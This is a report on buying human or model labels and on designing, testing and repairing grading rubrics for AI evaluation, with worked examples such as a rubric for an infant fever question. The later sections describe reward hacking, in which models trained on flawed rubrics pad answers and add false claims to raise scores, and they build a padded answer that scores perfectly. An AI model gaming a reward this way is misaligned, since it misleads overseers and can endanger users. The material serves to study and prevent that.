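Developers that own strong models still spend heavily on human data. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier, according to 茄子. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year to win more of that business. This spending shows that developers expect human data to be useful, but it doesn't show that every purchase works.

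Much of the spending on human labels pays for expert knowledge. PYMNTS reports that AI laboratories want doctors, lawyers and engineers, some of whom fear they are training their replacements, to teach and grade their models. A model used as a labeller is least reliable on problems it cannot solve itself, which are often the ones a developer most wants to teach.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured this effect in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They planted errors in good answers and had a model choose between a corrected version and one that was still wrong. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, and 72% of the time when it had needed a hint to fix it.

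Developers also pay people to devise hard new tasks. 硅星人 reports that demand has moved from simple labels to tasks, simulated environments and programs that verify results. These need checking too. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, and a review of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59%. 硅星人 also relays reports of experts putting their names on synthetic data, so buyers can't assume from a high price that people did the work.

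Model judges also need human checks. In a second experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected complaints that users had made to chatbots, and had models revise the answers with and without seeing the complaint. In cases where only the revision informed by the complaint fixed the problem, a strong model judge preferred that revision 34% of the time when a large model wrote the revisions, and 54% when a small model did.

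Those two figures are uncertain, because another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24). The result for planted errors is more certain, because the kappa there was 0.81. On revisions by the large model, the judge picked the corrected answer only 55% of the time.

Finally, only people can say what they want. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, which no judge could have known from the request. A model can predict what most people would like, but when users disagree with the prediction, the prediction is wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that if a developer relies on model labels alone, the preferences in its data no longer trace back to any sample of people.

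### A decision rule

A project manager can settle most cases with a small trial:

1. If a program can check the answer, as with code that must run, use the program.
2. Otherwise, have at least two people label a test set that covers each important kind of request. Keep it out of training.
3. Give a model the same items and the same instructions. For each kind of request, compare how often the model agrees with a person with how often two people agree. Read the disagreements to see whether they lean one way.
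4. Where the model matches people and its errors show no pattern, buy model labels. Start with a few hundred dollars' worth and stop when the test score stops rising.
5. Where the model falls short, buy human labels, from experts if the subject requires them. Try them first as examples to guide the model.
6. Where the question is what users want, ask users, however well the model scores.

Suppose a company wants to improve a chatbot's everyday writing and its tax advice. It buys 200 test comparisons of each kind and has two people label each one, at seven minutes a label. At $20 an hour for writing labellers and $100 an hour for accountants, the labour costs about $5,600. On writing, the two people agree 78% of the time and the model agrees with them 77% of the time. On tax, the figures are 82% and 66%.

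With 200 comparisons, each figure has a margin of about six points, so the gap on writing could be chance, but the gap on tax is probably real. If the writing disagreements show no pattern, the company can buy 20,000 model-labelled writing pairs for $200 to $400, instead of about $46,600 for human labels, and use the savings to pay accountants.

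## Writing a rubric that defines a good answer

A developer that decides to pay experts must also choose whether to buy comparisons or rubrics. Rubrics take longer to produce, so they are worth buying only if they provide something that comparisons can't.

### Whether a rubric is worth writing

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on the same 30 tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks included drafting a checklist for closing a share purchase and finding the weaknesses in a motion. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality, which the researchers set by asking for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities, such as precision and depth of analysis. They could then check which method ranked the answers in the intended order. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, gave 1,539 rubric scores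 and made 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparing two answers | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the better answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that a method reproduced the intended order, and 0 means that its order was unrelated to the intended one. Comparisons do much better on this measure than on single pairs because rank correlation is calculated from the pooled judgements of many lawyers on each task, so scattered errors cancel out. Pooling helped the rubrics little, probably because every lawyer applied the same criteria and the answers rarely differed in how they scored on them. On a typical criterion, a better and a worse answer earned the same points about three quarters of the time.

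Length accounts for part of the result. The excellent answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so a lawyer who preferred long answers would have chosen it almost every time. To test this, the researchers replaced the weaker answer in 300 pairs with a new version that was longer than the excellent answer, and twelve of the lawyers judged the pairs again. The rate at which lawyers chose the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

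If extra length helps an answer as much as brevity hurts it, lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time when both answers are the same length. Length would then account for about two thirds of the original advantage over chance. Comparisons would be not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, although nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. Longer legal answers may also be better, because they have room for exceptions and unusual cases. The study is therefore stronger evidence that comparisons are quick than that they are accurate. Other rubrics might also have done better than the ones Harvey supplied.

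A team that only wants to know which of two models lawyers prefer should probably pay lawyers to compare the models' answers. A rubric is worth writing when the team needs the reasons behind a score, or plans to reuse the criteria on later versions of a model or in training. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the two by giving lawyers a rubric to guide their comparisons.

### Why experts find rubrics hard to write

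Experts recognise some qualities that they can't easily list. Yang and colleagues name persuasive force and strategic judgement as examples from law. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) surveyed clinicians who had written rubrics for medical notes. The clinicians had most trouble writing criteria for treatment plans, patients' emotions and who had said what.

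Experts also leave out what seems obvious to them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a walking tour for elderly people. A good answer needs rest breaks and accessible routes, though the request mentions neither.

Good answers can take many forms, and a careless rubric rewards only the one its writer had in mind. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone looking for a restaurant in New York for a Tuesday dinner with a vegan friend. Many restaurants would do, so the criteria should check that the place is in the city, is open on Tuesday nights and serves vegan food. A criterion that named one restaurant would fail most good answers.

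The same problem arises with numbers, because two financial analysts can use different accepted definitions of a ratio and get different results. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) lists a correct value for each definition. An answer can use any of the definitions but can't mix them.

A rubric writer's standards can also change as they read more answers. A lawyer may not think to penalise invented court cases until an answer cites one. Projects differ on whether writers should see answers before they start. Zhang and colleagues had their writers work from the request alone, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to a favourite answer. Shah and colleagues had clinicians first read three to five notes and pick the best and the worst. A writer can get much of the benefit of both approaches by drafting the criteria from the request alone, then revising them after reading several answers.

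Writing a rubric is hard even after reading answers. The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, but only 3,060 consistently scored the author's favourite note above the author's least favourite. Some of the failures may have been early drafts that the author later fixed, but the clinicians clearly could not always write down why they preferred one note to another.

Some qualities are hard to judge with a yes-or-no test because they vary by degree. A story can be a little dull or very dull, so a criterion such as "the story holds the reader's interest" leaves each grader to decide how interesting a story must be to pass. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no checks may not suit creative writing.

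Rubrics for professional work contain few criteria about style. Such criteria make up only 3% of the total in ProfBench. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese legal test in which about 5% of the criteria concern clarity and structure. Style may matter less in these fields, but experts may also have written criteria only for what they could test.

### Drafting the criteria

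The projects described here follow broadly similar rules, which a writer can turn into a procedure:

1. List what the person asking needs, including what they did not think to mention.
2. Turn each need into one claim that a grader can mark as met or not met. "Cites the right statute and applies it to the facts" should be two criteria, because an answer can do one without the other.
3. Put everything the grader needs into the criterion, such as the correct figure, its unit and how far an answer may stray from it.
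4. Remove overlaps, so that an answer doesn't win or lose points twice for the same thing.
5. Give each criterion a weight that reflects how much it matters to the person asking.
6. Add penalties for statements that would do harm.
7. Mark which criteria are required and which are optional, and decide how the score will treat a missing requirement.
8. Write a sentence to justify each criterion. The ProfBench writers had to do this, and it tends to expose criteria that are there out of habit.

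*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the third step with a question from a patient who weighs 50 kg. If a criterion requires the right dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) for that weight, the grader knows exactly what to look for. A criterion that requires "all relevant clinical facts" works only if the grader already knows them all.

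Weights need a separate check because supporting details can end up with more points than the answer itself. Lee and colleagues' system divides 100 points equally among the parts of the request. A reviewing model may then move points, but the results the user asked for must end up with more than half of the total. In one case, the user asked for two debt ratios. Each ratio started at 25 points, as did a figure needed to calculate them. The reviewing model raised each ratio to 30 points and cut the intermediate figure to 15.

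Penalties can also distort a score. In JudgmentBench, the supplied rubrics deducted points for each instance of a fault. When GPT-5.4 graded the answers, excellent ones earned 0.9 more positive points than intermediate ones but lost 1.1 more in penalties. The excellent answers were also about twice as long, so the grader had more text in which to find faults. Removing the penalties made GPT-5.4's rankings much more accurate but made little difference to the lawyers' scores. Rubric writers can limit this distortion by reserving penalties for serious errors and applying each penalty only once.

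Labelling a criterion "required" has no effect on the score unless the scoring rule uses the label. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI research assistants, labels criteria as "must have" or "nice to have" but calculates the score from separate weights. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) passes an audit document only if it meets every applicable criterion. That rule makes sense for audit work that others will rely on. For most questions, a developer can instead cap the score of any answer that fails a required criterion.

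Rubrics have no standard number of criteria. RubricBench allows two to ten per request and mostly uses four to six, LexRubric averages 19, and ProfBench averages about 31. A longer rubric gives a more detailed diagnosis, but it costs more to write and apply. A long list of minor criteria can also outweigh the one that matters most.

Precise criteria can bring graders close to full agreement. On a sample of ProfBench's criteria, graders from the same profession reached a kappa of 0.912. Kappa was 0.715 in LIFESEARCH and averaged 0.622 among experienced analysts in *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a test of financial reports. The tasks differ too much to rank the rubrics by these figures, but the range shows that a yes-or-no format does not guarantee agreement.

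### A rubric for a baby's fever

Suppose a parent writes late at night that their six-week-old daughter has a temperature of 38.4°C, and asks whether to give her something and see how she is in the morning. Doctors treat a temperature of 38°C or more in a baby under three months as urgent, because babies this young can have a serious infection with few other signs.

Answer A is three sentences long. It tells the parent to take the baby to an emergency department now, because a fever at six weeks can mean a serious infection even if she seems well. It advises against giving paracetamol unless a doctor recommends it, and suggests telling the staff that she is six weeks old.

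Answer B is longer and warmer. It reassures the parent that fevers are common, suggests infant paracetamol and frequent milk feeds, and gives blue lips and difficulty breathing as reasons to call an ambulance. It ends by saying that the baby can stay at home if the fever comes down, and that otherwise the parent should ring the doctor in the morning.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
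| 1. Tells the parent to have the baby seen by a doctor now, without waiting for morning (required) | +10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2. Says that a fever at this age can mean a serious infection even if the baby seems well | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3. Gives at least two of these as reasons to call an ambulance: blue or grey skin, difficulty breathing, a seizure, being hard to wake | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| 4. Tells the parent not to give fever medicine unless a clinician advises it | +4 | 4 | 0 |
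| 5. Suggests telling medical staff the baby's exact age (optional) | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6. Says to keep offering milk feeds (optional) | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7. Says that the baby can stay at home if the fever comes down | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| 8. Recommends ibuprofen or aspirin | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **21** | **−3** |

The positive points add up to 28, so answer A scores 21/28, or 0.75, and answer B scores −3/28, or −0.11. A reader without medical training might well have preferred B for its detail and tone.

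An answer that doesn't say how urgent the fever is fails criterion 1 and misses out on 10 points. Criterion 7 adds a penalty for the dangerous claim that a falling temperature makes it safe to stay at home. Without that penalty, B would have scored 7/28, or 0.25, the same as a harmless answer that gave only the warning signs and the feeding advice.

An answer could fail criterion 1, by not telling the parent to seek help now, but meet every other positive criterion and score 18/28, or 0.64. Marking criterion 1 as required prevents this if answers that fail it cannot score above zero.

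Some of these choices are debatable. Answer A loses 5 points for leaving out the warning signs, but a parent already on the way to hospital needs them less. A paediatrician might cut that criterion to 2 points, which would raise A's score to 21/25, or 0.84. For a real project, a paediatrician should also check every line against local medical guidance.

### What expert rubrics cost

Published costs run from a few minutes to a few days of work per question, mostly because projects ask for different things.

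| Project | Labour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 17.7 minutes, or about $29.50, per accepted rubric | Usually about 5 criteria for a medical note |
| Chen and colleagues, LexRubric | About $154,000 in total | 649 questions with 12,337 criteria |
| Wang and colleagues, ProfBench | 10 to 20 hours per task | 80 tasks with about 31 criteria each |
| Wang and colleagues, LIFESEARCH | More than 4,500 hours in total | 203 tasks with 4,014 criteria |

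The clinicians worked quickly because they were given the case and the AI-written notes, and could start from a draft rubric. A ProfBench writer had to devise a problem that would challenge the best models of mid-2025, write 15 to 60 criteria and then grade three models' answers against each one. ProfBench banned the use of language models throughout. At $100 an hour, the rate Shah and colleagues assume, a ProfBench task would cost $1,000 to $2,000.

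Review takes up a good part of this time. ProfBench's reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement, and a task could go back and forth several times before they approved it. The writers were scientists, financiers and consultants who averaged more than five years' experience after their last degree, so a buyer should expect to pay for revision even when the writers are well qualified.

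For LexRubric, three legal experts worked on the rubric and reference answer for each of 872 questions, at a cost of $44 to $74 per expert per question. The team then tested the rubrics on three models of different strength and tried to repair those that failed to separate good answers from bad ones. It kept 649 questions. Discarding the rest raised the cost from $177 for each question the experts worked on to $237 for each one kept.

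HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 distinct criteria. Any developer can now grade a new model against these criteria without hiring a physician.

By a rough calculation, a rubric must be used dozens of times to repay its cost. JudgmentBench values the time of the lawyers hired through its data supplier at $125 an hour, so a comparison that takes 1.92 minutes costs about $4. LexRubric's $237 would pay for about 59 such comparisons on a single question, and the number would be higher if American lawyers had written the rubrics at their own rates. Cost alone therefore doesn't justify commissioning rubrics for a team that plans to grade ten answers to each question. A developer that will grade hundreds of answers to each question during training can spread the cost over many more answers.

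### Whether a model can write the rubric

Shah and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3 write a rubric for each of their 823 medical cases, at about two cents each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. Evidence from RubricBench suggests that the model's rubrics would often be worse. If they were as good, few people would need to pay for the clinicians'.

Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already decided which was better. Two people then judged 100 of the pairs using rubrics written by human experts, and again using rubrics written by Google's Gemini. They chose the better answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% of the time with Gemini's, where guessing would give 50%. The same people judged with both sets of rubrics, so the rubrics are the most likely cause of the gap.

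Seven model judges showed a similar pattern on the full set. They were right 39% to 57% of the time with no rubric, 47% to 60% with a rubric they wrote themselves, and 73% to 85% with one written by humans. Generating more criteria did not help. With only two human criteria per request, Gemini 3 Flash reached about 75%, well above its accuracy with any number of criteria it wrote itself.

The generated rubrics tended to reward answers that took a request at face value. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate, while the generated one checked the arithmetic and so favoured an answer that assumed 3%. On requests that a model should refuse, the generated rubrics often rewarded compliance, and judges using them were right only 25% to 39% of the time, compared with about 90% with human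 rubrics.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with the human ones. The best of five generation methods, which started from general criteria that people had chosen, recovered 54% of the human criteria. Depending on the method, 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. They call these "hallucinations", which is too harsh, because the term would include a sensible criterion that the human writer had overlooked.

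*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of research on rubrics, concludes that a poor rubric can be worse than none. In RubricBench's overall results, however, all seven models did better with their own rubrics than without any. The survey also warns, more usefully for a buyer, that rubrics from one model tend to be consistent with each other but differ from those of another model. Changing the model that writes the rubrics halfway through a project may therefore change the standard.

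The clinical study's results are more favourable. Seven versions of a note-writing system each produced ten notes per case. Shah and colleagues ranked the notes with two clinicians' rubrics and with o3's, then measured how closely the rankings matched using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Median agreement on the ranking | First four versions | Last three versions |
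|---|---|---|
| Between two clinicians' rubrics | 0.47–0.57 | 0.38–0.43 |
| Between a clinician's rubric and o3's | 0.34–0.44 | 0.42–0.46 |

For the early versions, o3's rubrics clearly agreed less with clinicians' rubrics than clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. The gap closed only when the notes improved and the median score rose from about 84% to about 95%. When most notes are good, they are harder to rank, and the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other. That drop explains much of the convergence, but not all of it, because the clinicians' agreement with o3 held steady or rose.

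### How both results can hold

The two studies gave the models different tasks. For a medical note, o3 had the transcript of the appointment and the patient's record, which together held most of what the note should contain. A RubricBench model had only a request and had to infer what the user had not stated.

The choice of examples widened the gap. Zhang and colleagues looked for hard cases, including pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. A buyer therefore can't use their 61% to predict how generated rubrics would do on ordinary requests. The medical notes, by contrast, all came from one system and followed one format.

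The studies also defined success differently. RubricBench tested whether a rubric led to the right answer. The clinical study tested whether o3 matched a clinician about as well as another clinician did, and the clinicians' rubrics agreed only moderately with each other. Every rubric had to include two set criteria, one for completeness and one for not repeating the patient's record. Since a typical rubric had about five criteria, this requirement alone would produce some agreement. Canvas Medical, which makes the note-writing system, paid for the study and employed several of its authors, so an independent replication would be valuable.

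Rankings can also agree when the rubrics miss something important, because a ranking uses only existing answers. Skalnes and colleagues tested for this in October 2026 with 105 HealthBench questions and more recent models. They had GPT-5.6 Terra edit its own answers as lightly as possible to satisfy every criterion in a generated rubric, then graded the edited answers with the physicians' rubric.

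Editing answers to follow rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, did not improve them by the physicians' criteria. Rubrics from Anthropic's Opus 5 led to a slight improvement. But when the researchers edited answers to fail the generated criteria, the physicians' scores fell substantially. Conventional measures did not show this difference and rated all three generators tested as moderately good.

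One explanation is that the generated rubrics covered the basics that a good answer already contained, but few of the further details physicians wanted. A developer can use such a rubric to detect when a new version of its model has become worse. But the rubric is a poor guide to improving a model that is already good, so training on it is risky.

### Dividing the work between experts and models

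Several projects now have experts do the parts of rubric writing that models do badly. In Lee and colleagues' system, experts write general guidance on evidence, calculation and points, and models apply it to each question. In a blind review, analysts preferred the resulting rubrics to those of other automatic methods, though the analysts worked for the company whose product they were judging. Huang and colleagues had a senior auditor write example rubrics, which a model extended to the remaining tasks. Licensed auditors then revised the rubrics after reading several models' work.

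A buyer can divide the work by risk in a similar way. Suppose a health company has 1,000 patient questions and wants a short rubric for each. Having clinicians write them all at $29.50 each would cost $29,500. The company could instead have a model draft all 1,000 for $20, pay clinicians $4,425 to write the 150 riskiest from scratch, and have them spend four minutes checking each of the other 850. At $100 an hour, the checking would cost $5,667 and the whole project about $10,100.

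The saving depends on how the clinician spends those four minutes. A clinician who reads a neat list of criteria will easily spot a wrong one, but may not notice that the most important one is missing. Before opening the model's draft, the clinician should therefore write down the one or two things a good answer must do. For the baby with a fever, the clinician would write only that the answer must tell the parent to get her seen now.

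## Testing a rubric and repairing it

A rubric that looks complete can still reward bad answers, so a buyer should test it before anyone grades with it at scale. Three faults can make a score misleading, and each needs a different repair.

| Fault | How it appears | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An ambiguous criterion | Two careful people grade the same answer differently | Reword the criterion |
| A grader who misapplies a clear criterion | Careful people agree with each other but not with the grader | Retrain or replace the grader |
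| A rubric that omits something important | Graders agree on every criterion, but the top-scoring answer isn't the best one | Add criteria or change the scoring |

A buyer who blames the graders when the rubric is at fault will waste money. In Zhang and colleagues' RubricBench study, people chose the better answer only 61% of the time with model-written rubrics but did much better with human-written ones, so hiring better graders would not have solved the problem.

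### The test, step by step

1. Collect about ten answers of varied quality to one question. Have two people grade them separately on every criterion.
2. List the criteria on which the two differ, and ask each person which words decided the verdict. Reword the criterion if both readings are reasonable. If a model will do the grading, compare its verdicts with those the two people settle on.
3. Ask someone to write a bad answer that scores as highly as possible.
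4. Have people who haven't seen the rubric rank all the answers, including the bad one, by overall quality. Look for pairs that the rubric puts in the opposite order.
5. Revise the rubric and repeat the test on new answers, since a rubric revised to fit ten answers will naturally do well on those ten.

The lawyers in JudgmentBench took a median of 4.73 minutes to score an answer with a rubric. At that pace, the first step takes 95 minutes and costs $158 at $100 an hour. That is more than five times what Shah and colleagues' clinicians cost per rubric. A project with a separate rubric for each of 1,000 questions could run the full test on 30 of them, including the riskiest, and then check the rest for the faults it found.

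### Disagreements about wording

A single plural in a rubric can make two graders disagree. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two people checked AI-generated pictures of objects such as the guide canes that blind people use. Their agreement on the final labels for the canes was only 0.64. The researchers then compared the verdicts criterion by criterion. One criterion required the cane to have "sections that are a white color", which one grader took to mean at least two white sections, while the criterion's writer had meant at least one.

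Agreement on that criterion was 0.88, and small disagreements add up across criteria. If two graders agree 88% of the time on each of four criteria, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all four for only about 60% of answers.

Two criteria can also each be clear but overlap. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) describes a test in which five experts labelled 500 sentences. The experts split between one pair of neighbouring criteria on 37.5% of the sentences that the pair covered. Rewording either criterion alone may not fix an overlap. The writer has to merge the two or state which takes priority.

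When models find and fix unclear wording in a rubric without human labels, they can come to agree more with each other without detectably agreeing more with human experts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five model judges, one of which, Claude Opus 5.5, also rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 from 0.577, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but allows more than two graders. Their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and casual dialogue, neither kind of agreement rose by as much as the researchers had decided in advance to count as an effect.

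The judges seem to have converged on one interpretation of the summary criteria, but it was no closer to the experts' interpretation. A rubric writer can therefore use disagreement among models to find criteria to check, but someone who knows a criterion's purpose should decide what it means.

### Clear criteria that graders misapply

Model judges apply criteria least reliably when the evidence is scattered through a long record. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models as judges of work by AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The test has 2,458 items, each with one criterion and either a research report or the full record of a coding task. Two groups of people independently labelled every item, agreed on 90.4% of them (a kappa of 0.808), and settled their differences by rechecking the evidence.

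Each score below averages a judge's accuracy on the criteria the work met and its accuracy on the criteria the work failed. A judge that marked every criterion as met would score 50.

| | Research reports | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 7,100 | 49,400 |
| People, before they settled differences | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Best model | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, an open model | 88.9 | 77.1 |

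So the best models of spring 2026 roughly matched people, and newer ones may do better. But the researchers had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and an untested rubric would still contain such criteria.

The judges erred mainly by accepting partial evidence as enough or by adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. In one case, a coding assistant was given hidden instructions to keep passwords secret and not to mention the rule. It refused to reveal a password but cited the rule as its reason. The criterion required the assistant not to quote or paraphrase its instructions, but the judge passed the response because the refusal was correct.

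Peng and colleagues also tested several ways of running a judge:

- Asking about four or five criteria at once lowered every tested model's score on coding tasks, often by ten points or more. On research reports it made little difference.
- Taking the majority of three to five verdicts from the same model gave most of the benefit of repeated voting. More votes can't correct an error that the model makes every time.
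- Telling the judge to be strict raised one weaker model's coding score by 11.8 points and lowered a stronger model's by 9.2. A buyer should therefore test the instructions on the model that will use them.

Leading models with similar scores made quite different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the overlap in errors averaged 16% on reports and 21% on coding tasks. A project can therefore run two different judges and send the items they disagree on to a person.

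*iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, reports better agreement between a model judge and people, at 95.7% of criteria with a kappa of 0.89. But only one person checked each of the 100 records, so the figures do not show how often two people would have agreed.

How often judges agree also depends on the type of criterion. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two model judges grade the same research reports. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those that called for lists or depth. OpenAI's research system scored 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 0.77 with Gemini 3 Flash, so a developer who changes judges midway can't compare scores from before and after the change.

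In a separate test on chatbot answers, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the answers labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. A penalty for wordiness would have little effect with such a judge, and a program that counts words is more dependable.

### A bad answer that scores well

The short answer to the fever question in the previous section told the parent to take the baby to an emergency department now, and scored 21 of 28 points. A tester can turn it into a worse answer with a perfect score:

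| Change, added to those above | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The original three sentences | 21 | 0.75 |
| Put 800 words about thermometers and the causes of fever before the advice | 21 | 0.75 |
| List the reasons to call an ambulance | 26 | 0.93 |
| Recommend milk feeds | 28 | 1.00 |
| Claim, wrongly, that teething often causes fevers like this | 28 | 1.00 |

A frightened parent might stop reading before reaching the instruction that matters. Marking the criterion for that instruction as required doesn't help, because the response includes the instruction and so meets the criterion. The criterion is clearly worded and the grader applied it correctly, but the rubric has no criterion for where the advice appears or whether the rest of the response is true.

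The writer can repair the rubric by requiring the advice to appear in the first three sentences and deducting 8 points for a false medical claim. The padded answer then loses 10 points for giving the advice too late and 8 for the claim about teething, which leaves 10/28, or 0.36. With the cap on answers that fail a required criterion, it scores zero. The original answer still scores 0.75.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of models trained on medical rubrics, reports a similar case. One trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters. According to a model judge, the answer failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

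Before any training, the researchers also measured the incentive to pad. They edited a model's answers to 300 medical questions and scored them again. Naming one more item from the rubric, without any analysis, raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the change of about one point from paraphrasing the answer. A developer can run this check on its own rubrics for little more than the cost of grading.

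### When a model trains on an incomplete rubric

Training makes whatever scores well more common, so it can reinforce answers that exploit such gaps without anyone intending it. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model's score rises this way but its answers do not improve.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) distinguished reward hacking that comes from judges' errors from reward hacking that comes from the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, from a collection built largely by automated methods. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers in some training runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, graded them in others. A panel of three models not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude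 Opus 4.6, then graded the answers again.

The researchers measured the judges' errors every 25 training steps. They took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

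The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's scores didn't show this decline, since they kept rising to the end of training. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge kept nearly all of its improvement.

The researchers used a model to sort 53,447 of these errors. In 36%, the judge had given credit when an answer met one part of a criterion that had several. In 35%, it had given credit for something the answer only implied, or for a claim without the required support. In the remaining 29%, it had accepted a related idea or topic in place of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in similar proportions. This is a good reason to split compound criteria whichever judge a project uses.

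A better judge did not solve the problem of omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B and had the panel compare its answers to 500 questions with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them. The same three models made both comparisons, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal.

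The panel's ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers attribute this to rubrics that mostly rewarded answers for mentioning things. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including a fact, a disclaimer or a feature of style. Only 8.6% depended on being correct or on leaving something out. Training raised the share of presence criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims.

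The instructions for judging without a rubric probably made the reversal larger. Under them, the panel had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. This standard is sensible for medicine, but it favours the original model's style. No people gave overall verdicts, and the team ran each training configuration only once.

HealthBench is a useful comparison because physicians wrote its rubrics and 22.5% of their weight depends on correctness or on leaving things out. On the 718 HealthBench questions where both methods produced a clear winner, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% with the rubrics and the original model on 57% without them. The smaller reversal fits the explanation, although the different questions could also account for it. A buyer can at least add up how much of a rubric's weight an answer could earn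 just by mentioning things.

### Changing how criteria combine

When a rubric's score is a weighted sum of its criteria, an answer can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes sorting the criteria into two to five groups and awarding a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", which cancels the group's points if it applies to the answer.

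The method turns a penalty into points for avoiding the fault, so criteria 1, 2 and 7 in the fever rubric, which concern urgency, would form a group worth 10 + 5 + 10 = 25 points. Criteria 4 and 8, on medicines, would together be worth 12 points, and the other three would together be worth 9. Grouping the criteria lowers the score of the answer that omitted the instruction to go now from 0.64 to (12 + 9)/46, or 0.46.

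The study trained a four-billion-parameter model under several scoring rules. It then measured performance on HealthBench's question-specific criteria and on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that was not used in training.

| Medical model | Question-specific criteria | Physicians' agreed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
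| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

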